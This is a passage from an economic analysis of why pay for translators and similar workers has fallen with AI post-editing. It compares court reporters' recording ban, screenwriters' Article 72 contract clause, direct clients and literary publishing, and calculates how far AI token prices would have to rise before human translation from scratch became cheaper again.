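*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports surveys on which pay changes people consider fair. In one scenario, a photocopying shop pays its employee $9 an hour while other shops have begun to hire people for $7. If the owner cut the employee's pay to $7, 83 percent of respondents thought it unfair. But if the employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7, 73 percent found it acceptable. In another scenario, a house painter switches his business to landscaping, where wages are lower, and keeps his assistants but cuts their pay from $9 to $7. Of the respondents, 63 percent found this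 cut acceptable.

An agency that moves a translator to post-editing is much like the painter. It can cut her pay without seeming to break the old agreement, because the job has a new name. It can also offer the lower rate to a freelancer it has never worked with, who has no old agreement to defend. The evidence consists of opinions about invented cases, but it suggests how a reference price could fail to prevent a pay cut and then keep pay from rising again.

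Remembered prices can also fade. In *Mistake #37* (2006), Simonsohn and Loewenstein found that Americans who moved from expensive cities rented pricier homes than those who came from cheap ones, but over time both groups adjusted to local prices. Rev also doubled its customer price, so buyers' memories don't always prevent an increase. Large agencies probably rely on memory even less, because they get new quotes constantly. But if every quote is low, new quotes won't correct their idea of a normal price.

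Some clients come back to human translators. Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators in Quebec whether clients had returned after an unsuccessful experience with AI, and got mixed answers with a lot of uncertainty. A test of reference prices would also require knowing whether the returning clients paid the old rate.

### Contracts and workflows built around the draft

A long contract can hold a rate down even if everyone agrees that the rate is too low. The companies in ELIS Research's 2025 survey reported an average gross margin of 38 percent on translation. If an agency pays a post-editor €0.05 a word and has no other direct costs, that margin implies a client price of about €0.08. Suppose the agency has promised this price for three years, but the machine drafts become useless after one. The agency would then lose about a cent on every word it paid someone €0.09 to translate from scratch,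 so it would have a strong reason to keep paying for post-editing until the contract ended.

Agencies are also organising more of their business around post-editing. Among the companies surveyed, post-editing's share of revenue rose by 7 percentage points in a year to 27 percent, and it dominated their growth plans for 2025. But human translation also grew, from 32 to 37 percent of revenue, so most of these companies still have the staff and suppliers to offer both.

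Workflows can be hard to change. The American telephone company AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators, even though mechanical switches could connect calls without them. Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that almost every other activity in the business depended on how operators connected calls, so the company had to adapt both the switches and its own organisation before automation could begin.

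A translation agency could change back more easily. It could send the translator the source text without the draft, as many already do for some clients. Its software, price lists and delivery times would have to change too, but that shouldn't take decades. Blanchard and Summers were sceptical of a similar explanation for unemployment, in which firms let their factories run down in a slump and can't rehire people afterwards. Investment had collapsed in the 1930s, yet employment recovered quickly in several countries once they began to rearm. Contracts and workflows are therefore a better explanation for a delay of a few years than for a permanent fall in pay.

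### What displaced workers lose

Skills can decay when people stop using them. Blanchard and Summers accepted that this happens to the unemployed, but doubted that it could explain all of Europe's persistent unemployment. Studies of displaced workers, who lost long-held jobs through no fault of their own, give better evidence of how skill decay harms the workers themselves.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow people who left a struggling employer after at least six years there. Compared with similar workers who kept their jobs, they lost an average of 25 percent of their earnings a year over the long term. The losses were substantial even for people who found work in similar firms.

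In *Did Timing Matter*, Rinz (2019) lists this study among ten on persistent or permanent harm from job loss, and notes that such research often focuses on prime-age workers with steady employment, and occasionally only on men. Most translators don't fit that description. In the European survey, 77 percent of freelancers were women. Freelancers also usually lose clients one at a time.

Lower hourly pay accounts for most of the long-term earnings loss among displaced workers. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020) used linked employer-employee records to study people who lost jobs in the Great Recession. Their hourly wages dropped when they lost their jobs and recovered "sluggishly at best". Losing a job at a firm that paid everyone unusually well explained only a quarter of the fall in hourly wages. The results point to the loss of specific skills, or of a job that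 suited the worker particularly well, as the main causes.

Technology is part of the reason those skills lose value. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skills employers asked for in almost all online vacancies to estimate how much each occupation had changed. They attribute 45 percent of the decline in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in workers' old occupations require skills they don't have, so they move to occupations where their existing skills are still useful but pay less. Braxton and Taska find that this result comes mainly from people who left the occupations most exposed to technological change.

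Telephone operators are a closer parallel to translators, because a machine took over their main task. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the American cities where AT&T introduced mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940. A Cato Institute brief on the research, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, reports that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, quickly and permanently. Feigenbaum and Gross traced the operators to the next census and compared them with working women of the same age, race and family situation in similar neighbourhoods, in cities that had automated and cities that hadn't.

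A decade later, operators from the automated cities were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working. But young women who came of age after the change were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, because clerical and service work grew as operating jobs disappeared. If translation follows this pattern, a translator of 50 has more to lose than a graduate, who may find other work if they can't become a translator.

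These studies are strong evidence that one shock can lower a person's earnings for years, but much weaker evidence about the rate of pay for a skill. Automatic switching never went away, so the operators' case doesn't show what would have happened to pay if it had. An occupation can also grow while some of its existing workers lose out. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with job descriptions to distinguish technologies that save labour from those that make workers more productive. Technologies that make workers more productive raised an occupation's employment and total wages, but lowered the earnings growth of its older and highly paid workers.

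### How many translators are leaving?

Experienced workers who leave take their skills with them, and some won't come back even if conditions improve. Surveys suggest that many are considering leaving. They include the 23 percent of European freelancers who were considering giving up freelance work. In Quebec, 29.4 percent of 197 respondents were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and another 17.8 percent were undecided. Bowker and Rodrigues compare the Quebec results with a British survey by Sakamoto and colleagues, in which 66 percent agreed that they would stay for at least five more years.

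Far fewer people may leave than say they might. In a 2026 survey of creative workers by Creative Boom, 38 percent were considering a job change, but only 7.5 percent planned to leave the creative industry. Membership of ATLF, the French association of literary translators, fell by 2.6 percent in a year, from 890 to 867. ATLF's *Rapport activites 2025* (2026) attributes most of that fall to a drop in trainee members. Book translators have less to fear from post-editing than many other translators, but the membership figures reflect what people did rather than what they were considering.

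Finding the work fulfilling also gives many translators a reason to stay despite low pay. Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026), in *Love's labour's found*, analysed answers collected from 216 UK freelancers in October 2023. The freelancers were especially dissatisfied with their earnings and prospects, yet most still found the work fulfilling. Penet and colleagues warn that conditions may soon reach a "tipping point" for many of them. Until then, people who love the work may go on accepting rates that would drive others away, which makes it easier for agencies to keep rates low.

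Blanchard and Summers raise a difficulty that applies here too. If leaving is hard to reverse, a worker who expects the bad times to end should wait. Translators may be leaving because they expect the bad times to last. In the European survey, 77 percent of language companies blamed the decline in business on structural changes in the industry, and only 14 percent were confident that business would return to normal. If the 77 percent are right, the cause of low pay hasn't gone, and hysteresis isn't needed to explain why pay doesn't recover.

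*Work Prospects for Linguists* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) describes a poll of members of the Chartered Institute of Linguists in which a majority were optimistic or neutral about their work in 2026, while 42 percent were pessimistic.

### Fewer courses and fewer first jobs

Beginners have lost confidence fastest. Girletti and Lefer report that the share of European translators with less than two years' experience who saw freelancing as a viable long-term career fell from 69 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025. The size of the drop is uncertain because the survey reaches few people under 30 and different people answer each year. But students who had done an internship were also much more pessimistic about jobs than those who hadn't.

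Universities are also training fewer linguists. European university staff reported falling student numbers in 2024. The drop in average enrolment was clearest in bachelor's programmes and not yet fully visible in master's programmes, where many translators specialise. In the UK, 28 universities have closed modern languages degrees since 2014, according to ITI's *The strategic case for languages in UK higher education* (2026), a report by three bodies that represent linguists and translation companies. *Interpreter pressures* (Harding-Esch, 2026) describes news reports that some leading UK universities appear ready to do the same, most prominently Nottingham.

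The British decline began before neural machine translation existed, so AI can't have started it. Languages made up under 3 percent of the A-levels, or school-leaving exams, that pupils took in 2024, and Harding-Esch links the latest threats to universities' financial problems. Many translators begin with a languages degree, though it isn't a translation degree. A closed department is still slow to rebuild, because the university would have to hire staff and recruit students, who would need three or four years to graduate and longer to become good translators.

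Graduates also need someone to give them practice. In Quebec, a degree leads to the title of certified translator only if it includes a work placement. Bowker and Rodrigues asked whether AI had changed translators' willingness to supervise these placements. Of the 48 people in a position to supervise, 13 were no longer willing, 10 were less willing and 7 were more willing. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, a major employer of translators, also plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

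In China, the loss of first jobs has affected interpreters too. Tianyi, one of the four people interviewed in the Huxiu article, trained as an interpreter when beginners could still get low-paid work at small forums, campus lectures and factory negotiations. Clients now want five or ten years of experience for important meetings. Beginners can still accompany visitors at trade fairs for 300 to 500 yuan a day, but this doesn't lead to better work. Tianyi now works in another field and interprets only occasionally.

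### Why scarcity should raise pay

The loss of workers and training places could also raise rates. If experienced translators leave and few beginners replace them, clients who need a person will have to compete for those who remain, and rates will rise. Because it takes years to train a translator, newcomers can't quickly push rates down again. On this argument, low pay eventually corrects itself, and the loss of training places strengthens the correction.

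Research on unemployment gives the argument some support. *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986) discusses the theory that the long-term unemployed put much less downward pressure on wages than the recently unemployed. Likewise, a translator who left five years ago and has lost touch with her clients no longer competes with those who stayed. Some freelancers in the European survey expect competition to ease as colleagues and agencies leave, and in-house translation departments expect suitable people to become harder to find.

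Whether pay rises when workers leave a profession depends on what else happens. Take a market of 100 translators who can each complete 500,000 words a year and won't work for less than €0.05 a word. At that rate, clients order 50 million words a year, so every translator is fully occupied and earns €25,000. Each additional cent on the rate reduces orders by 10 million words. Now suppose 20 of the translators leave.

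| What else happens | Words the trade can complete | New rate | Yearly income of a translator who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 million | €0.060 | €30,000 |
| Clients switch to uncorrected machine output if the rate passes €0.055 | 40 million | €0.055 | €27,500 |
| 20 less experienced people take the empty places | 50 million | €0.050 | €25,000 |
| Clients order a fifth less at every rate | 40 million | €0.050 | €25,000 |

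In the first row, clients order 50 million words at the old rate but translators can complete only 40 million, so the rate rises by a cent until orders and supply match. In the second row, machines limit the increase by giving clients a cheap alternative. In the other rows, supply and orders still match at the old rate.

When some translators leave, the incomes of those who stay can also rise without any change in the rate. If clients had cut their orders by a fifth before anyone left, each of the 100 translators would have had only 400,000 words a year and earned €20,000. After 20 of them left, the other 80 would be fully occupied again and earn €25,000, or 25 percent more, at the same €0.05 a word. A survey of rates would not show this gain.

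If buyers can't judge quality, careful translators leaving could even lower the rate, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. In that case, scarcity helps only translators who can prove they are good.

So far there is little sign of a general shortage. In the 2025 European survey, 30 percent of language companies reported increasing their recruitment efforts, down from 45 percent the year before, and ELIS Research concludes that recruiting is becoming easier. Freelancers expected the number of providers in their local market to fall slightly, but also expected much stronger competition for the remaining work.

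Demand may be falling faster than supply. Half of the companies reported lower revenue in 2024, by 19 percent on average, and 18 percent reported higher revenue, by 16 percent on average. If revenue didn't change at the rest, the average company lost about 7 percent. If one in five of the European freelancers who are considering leaving did so, the trade would lose less than 5 percent of its European freelancers. The comparison is rough, since revenue also falls when prices do and large companies have done better than the small ones in the survey.

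Part-time translators can delay a shortage further. Pan Ting, the Chinese patent translator, takes more work when the market is good and less when it is bad. In Europe, 23 percent of freelancers work part-time. If rates began to rise, part-time translators could work more hours within weeks, long before a university could train anyone new.

A shortage is more likely in fields where few people qualify and clients can't accept a machine's mistakes. Medical interpreting at important meetings and court reporting, which requires a licence in many American states, may be examples. Agencies have many more people to choose from for ordinary commercial texts, and even a shortage there could raise the rate only until clients decided to use the machine's output as it is.

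## Where have rates held up or recovered?

California's court reporters and Hollywood's screenwriters have kept their pay, or at least their minimum pay, although machines can do part of their work cheaply. A state law protects the reporters by banning most recording in California's courts, and a union contract protects the screenwriters by barring studios from paying them less for working from AI drafts. Translators who work for direct clients or literary publishers have no such rules, so it is less clear what, if anything, has protected their rates. Charging customers more isn't enough to make workers' rates recover. Rev doubled its price, but its lowest rate for transcribers stayed below the 2019 level.

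### Court reporters and the ban on recording

Court reporters usually take down hearings in machine shorthand and certify the transcript. Audio equipment has been able to capture the words for decades, and federal courts and many states commonly use recordings for the official record. A California statute forbids this in most cases. Courts there may record minor criminal cases and smaller civil ones when no reporter is available, but until August 2026 they had no general permission to record family, probate or larger civil cases.

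California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California* estimates the median salary and benefits of a court-employed reporter at about $205,000 a year. Salaries alone are lower, at about $83,000 to $101,000 in Merced Superior Court's *Court Reporter Career Information*, but that is still well above the occupation's US median. Reporters also earn fees for transcripts, which the legislature raised by about 30 percent in 2021. Since 2023 about three quarters of the state's trial courts have raised their salary ranges, and Los Angeles now offers new reporters a signing bonus of up to $50,000. Even so, some posts stay empty. BenitoLink's *California court reporter shortage has direct effect on San Benito County trials* describes one that had been vacant for almost a year despite a salary of up to $121,388 and a $27,000 bonus.

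Courts are making these offers partly because reporters are scarce. With plenty of applicants, they could fill their posts for less, even under the ban. California employs 1,101 court reporters and needs another 458. Training usually takes three to four years, and only 53 percent of the candidates in the last three dictation exams passed. The state issued 176 new licences in the 2024–25 financial year, and almost half of active licences are at least 30 years old. This shortage raised pay because the ban also stopped courts that couldn't find a reporter from using a cheaper recording instead, whereas ordinary translation has no such ban.

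The ban didn't guarantee reporters the work. Between April 2023 and March 2026, 71 percent of the 4.2 million hearings in family, probate and larger civil cases had no verbatim record, because courts could neither find a reporter nor legally record the hearings. Reporters' associations blame the courts for the shortage. In *California Supreme Court expands electronic recording access for indigent litigants*, the president of one association cites years of layoffs, retirement buyouts and poor recruitment.

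Higher pay has barely increased the number of court reporters so far. Between January 2023 and March 2026, the courts hired the equivalent of 382 full-time reporters and lost 366. Almost half of the new hires were voice writers, who repeat what people say into a microphone for speech recognition software to transcribe. Voice writers need much less training than shorthand reporters, so technology may make the job easier to enter, and eventually lower its pay, even if the ban survives.

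### How far courts have let the machines in

In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct* (Guerrero, 2026), the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously that trial courts must give people who can't afford a private reporter a way to get an official record. If no reporter is available, the court has to record the hearing. The ban on recording still applies to everyone else, but the exception could be large. A private reporter costs an average of $3,300 a day at trial, and Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero wrote that perhaps most individual litigants can't use this option.

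The ruling may not lower reporters' pay soon, because the new recordings will mostly cover hearings that had no reporter anyway. As some early evidence, Daily Journal's *LASC boosts incentives for court reporters* (2024) reports that the Los Angeles court increased its bonuses for reporters two months after it authorised recording in certain civil cases in September 2024. In the longer run, a court that can record has less reason to compete for reporters. The reporters' associations also fear that courts will create the "unavailability" of reporters that allows them to record.

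At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026) points out that a poor litigant with a recording may still lack the transcript needed for an appeal. Someone has to type the transcript or correct a machine's draft. But Government Technology reports that North Dakota's court administrator has proposed recording every hearing, letting software produce the transcripts and ending the per-page fees that reporters receive.

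In Minnesota, the *MN Human Oversight bill draft* would define "human oversight" of an AI-made court record as review and certification by a qualified reporter, a transcriber or other authorised court staff. This would keep a person involved, but the job would become post-editing. Medical transcriptionists also had to check every machine draft, and many got half the rate for it. A rule that requires a human check therefore protects quality more than pay, whereas California's ban protected pay by keeping the cheap machine out of the courtroom.

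### The screenwriters' clause

Hollywood's writers didn't ban AI drafts. They made it pointless to use one as a reason to pay less.

A studio normally pays more for a new screenplay than for a rewrite. If an AI draft counted as an existing screenplay, a studio could generate one and hire a writer to "rewrite" it at the lower fee, much as an agency orders post-editing. The contract that ended the 2023 strike prevents this. Under Article 72 (Writers Guild of America, 2023), a company that gives a writer an unpublished AI draft to work from must disclose the draft's origin. The draft doesn't count as "assigned material", the contract's term for company-supplied existing material that can lower the minimum fee. It also can't reduce the writer's credit or take away her "separated rights", the rights that writers keep in their original stories.

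The contract gives two examples, one with an AI screenplay and one with an AI story for television. The table applies them to the fees in the Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), which are valid until May 2027.

| What the writer does with the AI text | Minimum if it counted as existing material | Minimum under Article 72 | Discount the clause prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites a screenplay for a film costing $5 million or more | $46,152 | $126,899 | 64% |
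| Rewrites a screenplay for a cheaper film | $30,273 | $61,990 | 51% |
| Turns a story into a script for an hour of prime-time network television | $31,225 | $47,460 | 34% |

Under the clause, the film minimum is $103,822 for a screenplay plus $23,077 because the writer had no assigned material. Without it, studios could have cut rates by as much as in translation and medical transcription, or more.

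The contract also affects who benefits when AI saves time. A company can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write. A writer may choose to use one only with the company's consent, but what she hands in counts as her own work and earns the full fee, so if she finishes in half the time, her hourly pay doubles.

The clause covers only AI text that nobody has published or exploited, although companies promise not to publish AI text just to evade it. Once the first writer has rewritten the AI draft, the studio can hire a second at the ordinary rewriting fee. The clause also doesn't protect pay above the minimum. For example, a studio could cite its AI draft and offer $300,000 to a successful writer who usually gets $500,000 for a screenplay, without breaking the rule. Studios can also order fewer scripts. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) mentions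 that industry contraction has reduced the number of jobs, though it doesn't attribute this to AI.

It is also unclear how often studios would have tried to pay a rewriting fee for an AI draft. The writers won the clause less than a year after ChatGPT came out, before the practice could become normal, so there was no lower standard rate to reverse. That probably made the clause easier to win than a similar one would be in translation.

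### What the 2026 negotiations changed

The rewriting clause didn't change in the next round of bargaining. The only change to Article 72 in the agreement published by the Writers Guild of America (2026) concerns training data. A company that sells a licence to use writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can ask to discuss the deal, including "remuneration, if any", but the change doesn't entitle writers to a payment.

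The negotiators also created a $57,500 minimum for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing high-budget screenplay. That is 25 percent more than the minimum for an ordinary rewrite, but less than half of what a studio owes a writer who reworks an AI screenplay. Studios would therefore still save a lot if they could get rid of Article 72.

Most minimums rose by 1.5 percent in 2026 and will rise by 3 percent in each of the next three years. According to Screen Daily (2026), 90 percent of voting members approved the deal. It runs until May 2030, and AI drafts are likely to improve while the clause is in force.

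### Why freelancers can rarely copy the writers

A minimum fee works only if the studio can't easily hire someone else for less. According to a Writers Guild of America presentation for producers, Working Rule 8 forbids members to work for a company that hasn't signed the Guild's contract. A studio that wants experienced screenwriters therefore has to sign and pay at least the minimums. By contrast, if a translator objects to the rate, an agency can usually send the file to another, perhaps in a different country.

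Competition law is another obstacle. Hollywood's writers generally work as employees, and American labour law lets employees bargain together, but competition law usually treats a freelancer as a small business. If a hundred freelance translators agreed not to work for less than €0.09 a word, they could be breaking the same rules as shops that fixed the price of bread. An association that publishes minimum rates for its members runs a similar risk.

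In 2022, the European Commission issued guidelines that relaxed its approach to collective agreements for solo self-employed people, who work for themselves and have no employees. The guidelines treat some of them as comparable to employees, including those who get at least half of their work income from one client and those who work through digital labour platforms. The Commission also promised not to act against agreements that solo self-employed people reach with a much stronger buyer, such as a company with at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover.

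A large translation agency would easily meet that test, so an association could now try to negotiate a minimum post-editing rate with one. But the guidelines cover agreements with a buyer, not a price list that translators set among themselves, and they don't oblige any agency to negotiate. Many small agencies may fall below the thresholds, and translators with several clients may not earn half their income from any one of them. It is unclear whether any translators have used the guidelines to win a minimum rate.

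Even a signed agreement would need a rule like Working Rule 8. Suppose an agency uses 100 translators and agrees to pay the 60 who belong to an association at least €0.07 a word for post-editing. If the other 40 accept €0.05 and have time to spare, the agency can send them more of the work, leaving the members with a better rate but fewer jobs.

### Are direct clients a protection?

In the Belgian survey by Girletti and Lefer, 67 percent of translators were satisfied with their income from direct clients, but only 33 percent were satisfied with their income from agencies. The average rates differ too. The table gives them per word, with the number of respondents in brackets.

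| Languages | Agencies | Direct clients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch to French | €0.10 (25) | €0.12 (30) | +20% |
| English to French | €0.09 (12) | €0.13 (11) | +44% |
| French to Dutch | €0.09 (12) | €0.13 (16) | +44% |
| English to Dutch | €0.09 (8) | €0.11 (7) | +22% |

Differences in talent can't explain most of the gap in translators' satisfaction between direct clients and agencies, even if the best translators find direct clients and would earn more anywhere. Of those who offered translation, 87 percent worked for direct clients and 78 percent for agencies, so at least 65 percent worked for both. Many of the same people were therefore comparing the two kinds of client.

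Selection among clients and jobs is harder to rule out. A company that looks for its own translator may care more about quality than one that leaves the choice to an agency. Translators can also drop direct clients who pay badly, and those clients then disappear from the survey.

Much of the extra that direct clients pay translators may be money an agency would otherwise have kept. At the gross margin of 38 percent that European companies reported, an agency that pays €0.09 a word charges its client about €0.145. A direct client who pays the translator €0.13 still saves money. This would also have been true before machine translation, so the higher rate isn't evidence that direct clients' rates have held up against it.

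The translator also has to do some of the agency's work. If every ten hours of translating for direct clients require three extra unpaid hours of finding customers, negotiating and invoicing, a 44 percent higher rate raises hourly pay by only 11 percent. Some respondents said they struggled to find direct clients, and others were afraid to raise their rates in case they lost long-standing ones.

The best evidence that working for direct clients protects translators' rates is that these clients rarely order post-editing. Of the 70 translators who gave details about this service, 80 percent provided it to agencies and 16 percent to direct clients. But direct clients can also use a machine instead of hiring a translator, and some respondents said that AI had reduced demand from theirs. This resembles the online marketplace that Yilmaz and colleagues studied, where translators lost jobs while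 prices barely changed. Working for direct clients therefore seems to protect a translator's rate better than the amount of work.

### Literary translation

Literary translators sell to publishers, who usually care about style and whose readers may notice a bad sentence. AI drafts can already speed up this work, as the experiment with Margaret Atwood's novel showed, so a lack of usable machines doesn't explain why literary translation hasn't moved to post-editing.

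In March 2026 the writers' organisation PEN America published a report on literary translation based on interviews with 17 translators and 20 editors. Publishers Weekly (2026) summarises its findings on pay. In a 2022 Authors Guild survey, literary translators earned an average of 13 cents a word, but the largest group got 10 cents or less. An editor at Catapult Books told PEN America that her press typically pays 12 to 16 cents. This suggests that Catapult's rates are still near the 2022 average, but the survey mostly predates ChatGPT and there is no newer average for comparison.

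Catapult pays this money as an advance on a 1 percent royalty. At 13 cents a word, the translator of an 80,000-word novel gets $10,400. If the royalty is 1 percent of an $18 cover price, the book has to sell almost 58,000 copies before she earns anything more. The royalty is therefore unlikely to make up for a lower word rate.

Part of the protection comes from independent and nonprofit presses, which published 86 percent of translated titles in the United States, according to a 2019 analysis. Many of these presses see translators as allies, but they often have little money. In the Authors Guild survey, 36 percent of translators depended on their publisher winning a grant to be paid at all. Grants support books that the market wouldn't, but a translator whose fee depends on one can lose the job when the funding ends.

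There is selection here too, because the presses that choose to publish a difficult foreign novel are the least likely to want a machine draft. Publishers with other priorities have begun to switch. In January 2026 the French division of Harlequin, which publishes romance novels, stopped using many of its in-house translators and moved to AI tools with freelance post-editors. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis uses AI for books whose audience it considers too small to justify a human translation, so this use may displace less paid work. Literary translators' rates seem to depend more on whether the publisher would accept a corrected machine draft than on whether the text is a novel.

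### Labels, disclosure and campaigns

The Writers Guild's clause requires disclosure, but the rule about the fee is what protects writers' pay. A translator who gets a post-editing job already knows that a machine wrote the draft, so disclosure wouldn't raise her rate.

Requiring translators to tell clients or the public when they use AI could make people who work without it easier to find, but it might lower post-editors' pay further. In experiments by Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, participants paid workers less when they knew the workers had used AI. PEN America proposes that translators should be able to refuse to let their work be used to train AI, and be paid if they allow it. That could bring in extra money, but it wouldn't set a price for the next translation.

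A "human-made" label could work like the guarantees in Akerlof's theory, but only if someone verifies it, because otherwise sellers who use AI can add the same label. A label also doesn't help when the buyer has little use for better work. Nobody has measured how much more clients pay for human-made work, even for handmade illustration.

ATRAE, the association of Spain's audiovisual translators, is appealing to the public and the industry through its campaign *Traducción humana*, which has a manifesto that people can sign and videos that show mistakes in machine-translated films, series and games. There is no sign so far that the campaign has raised subtitling rates. It may make viewers less tolerant of bad subtitles, and a streaming service that feared complaints might then raise its minimum standard. But the service could demand better post-editing to meet that standard without raising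 pay.

ATRAE also defends translators who refuse to post-edit. Refusal puts more direct pressure on rates than a petition does, but the translator loses a job each time, and it works only if the agency can't find someone else to post-edit the draft.

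## Would pay recover if AI services became more expensive?

Rates could also recover without a ban or a union contract if machine drafts became so expensive that agencies went back to ordering translations from scratch. Some AI prices rose in late 2026. But a draft costs so little compared with a translator's fee that its price would usually have to rise at least a hundredfold for agencies to switch back, and people who correct drafts might then earn less.

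### Where AI prices stand

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. They charge more for the text the model produces (output) than for the text a customer sends (input). Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Google's flagship models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November 2026, and at $4 and $20 from 1 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* that the increase took effect on schedule. Google plans to double the prices of some cheaper models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1 January 2027.

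In each case Google is ending an introductory discount, and companies sometimes cancel such increases. In August 2026 Anthropic cancelled a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a dated log of price changes. Google also charges half price to customers who can wait for their results, so an agency without urgent deadlines can still use Argon for $2 and $10.

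Meanwhile, the average price customers pay has fallen. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average was 39 percent lower in November than in October, so spending grew by only 8 percent. The average is weighted by use, so it falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company cuts a price.

But the cost of providing AI rose in the same month, with rents for three widely used AI chips up 4.4 to 10.9 percent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that the gap between falling prices and rising costs makes lasting profits unlikely any time soon. AI companies may eventually have to charge more. Phillips attributes the low prices to cheaper open-source models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which could end.

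Some companies' AI bills have grown enormously despite the lower prices. Moneywise's *Humans suddenly look better than AI when it comes to company costs* reports that Microsoft's engineers used up the company's 2026 AI budget on Anthropic's Claude in the first few months of the year. An Nvidia vice president says computing costs far more than the employees on his team. Most of this spending is on software development, where AI agents work through a task in many steps and reread long files along the way. In Faisal's example, a single step with 20,000 input and 5,000 output tokens cost 9 cents on Argon in November and 18 cents in December. A development team might run 10,000 such steps a month.

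### How much would a draft have to cost?

An agency that orders post-editing pays for the machine draft and for the correction. If *r* is the from-scratch rate, *p* the post-editing rate and *m* the price of the draft, all per word, post-editing is cheaper as long as *m* + *p* is less than *r*. The break-even machine price is therefore:

*m* = *r* − *p*

At the typical Belgian rates of €0.09 and €0.05, that is €0.04 a word, or €40 for 1,000 words.

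A 1,000-word text is roughly 1,500 tokens long, and so is its translation. The input costs 0.6 cents at $4 per million tokens and the output costs 3 cents at $20 per million, for a total of 3.6 cents. The organisers of the 2025 WMT round paid almost the same per word for GPT-4.1's translations. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, the machine price would have to rise about 1,100-fold to reach the break-even point.

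A model that reasons before it answers costs more, because Google bills the reasoning as output. Agents that draft, check terms and revise would use even more tokens. The token counts in the last two rows below are generous assumptions.

| How the machine translates 1,000 words | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Rise needed to reach €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1,500 | 1,500 | $0.04 | 1,100 times |
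| With ten tokens of reasoning for each token of translation | 1,500 | 16,500 | $0.34 | 120 times |
| With several agents that draft, check and revise | 100,000 | 50,000 | $1.40 | 29 times |

A more expensive model would narrow the gap further. Anthropic charges $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens for a fast version of Claude Fable 5.2, which would raise the cost in the last row to $5.60, a seventh of the break-even price. But few agencies would choose it for an instruction manual. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 and $2.50, so it could translate the same 1,000 words directly for less than half a cent.

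Rising chip rents wouldn't close the gap quickly either. The steepest increase in November was 10.9 percent, for Nvidia's B200. If the price of a direct translation rose that much every month, it would take more than five and a half years to reach €40.

### Where the draft saves little time

Part of the €0.04 gap may come from lower hourly pay rather than time saved. If translators refused any post-editing job that paid less per hour than translating from scratch, the agency would have to pay *r* divided by the speed-up, and the break-even machine price would depend on how much the draft speeds up the work. The table applies this calculation to speed-ups from the earlier experiments and agency records, with a from-scratch rate of €0.09.

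| Work | Speed-up | Post-editing rate that keeps hourly pay level | Break-even machine price per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 2.30 | €0.039 | €51 |
| All 11 language pairs in Terribile's records | 1.66 | €0.054 | €36 |
| German to Italian, finance | 1.09 | €0.083 | €7 |
| English to Swedish | 0.93 | €0.097 | Below zero |

For the German to Italian finance texts, the agents in the previous table would need to become only about five times as expensive for the agency to lose its financial reason to use them. For English to Swedish, post-editing saves money only because the translator accepts less per hour. Without that lower rate, the agency would have no financial reason to use the machine even if it were free, so the translator's power to refuse the lower rate matters more than the price of AI. These speed-ups come from older systems, and drafts from newer ones may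 save more time.

### Transcription and pictures

Machine transcription costs about half a cent a minute. Google converts each second of audio into 25 tokens, and one of its models for live speech costs $3 per million audio tokens and $4.50 per million text tokens. A minute of speech containing 150 words uses 1,500 audio tokens and roughly 200 text tokens, which together cost 0.54 cents.

Rev charges customers $1.99 a minute for a finished human transcript, almost 370 times the price of a raw machine transcript. That ratio doesn't give the break-even machine price, because Rev's transcribers often start from a machine draft too.

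The formula applies to medical transcription, where correcting saves the employer 4 cents a line at Kivi's average rates. A 65-character line holds about 11 words, so a doctor who dictates 150 words a minute produces almost 14 lines, which saves the employer about 55 cents a minute. The machine price would have to rise about 100-fold to cancel that saving.

Suppose, for illustration, that an illustrator charges £350 for a drawing that takes a day and £175 for half a day repairing an AI image. Google charges between 3.4 and 24 cents per image, depending on the model and the resolution. A client who generates 50 images at the top price before finding a usable one has spent $12. That price would have to rise to about 15 times its current level, or somewhat more because a pound is worth more than a dollar, before a new drawing became as cheap as a repaired AI image. The client's time looking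 through the 50 images probably cost more than the images did.

The price gap between AI and human work is smallest for very cheap work. Some of the Bangladeshi freelancers in Hasan's study were competing with people who sold logos for $1. Four attempts at Google's price of 24 cents each cost 96 cents, so a client who wants a high-resolution image saves almost nothing by generating it himself. If Google doubled its price, the designer could charge nearly $2 before the client would save money by using AI. But designers who use AI themselves would have higher costs too, and the client could switch to a model that costs 3.4 cents per image.

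### Why expensive drafts could hurt correctors

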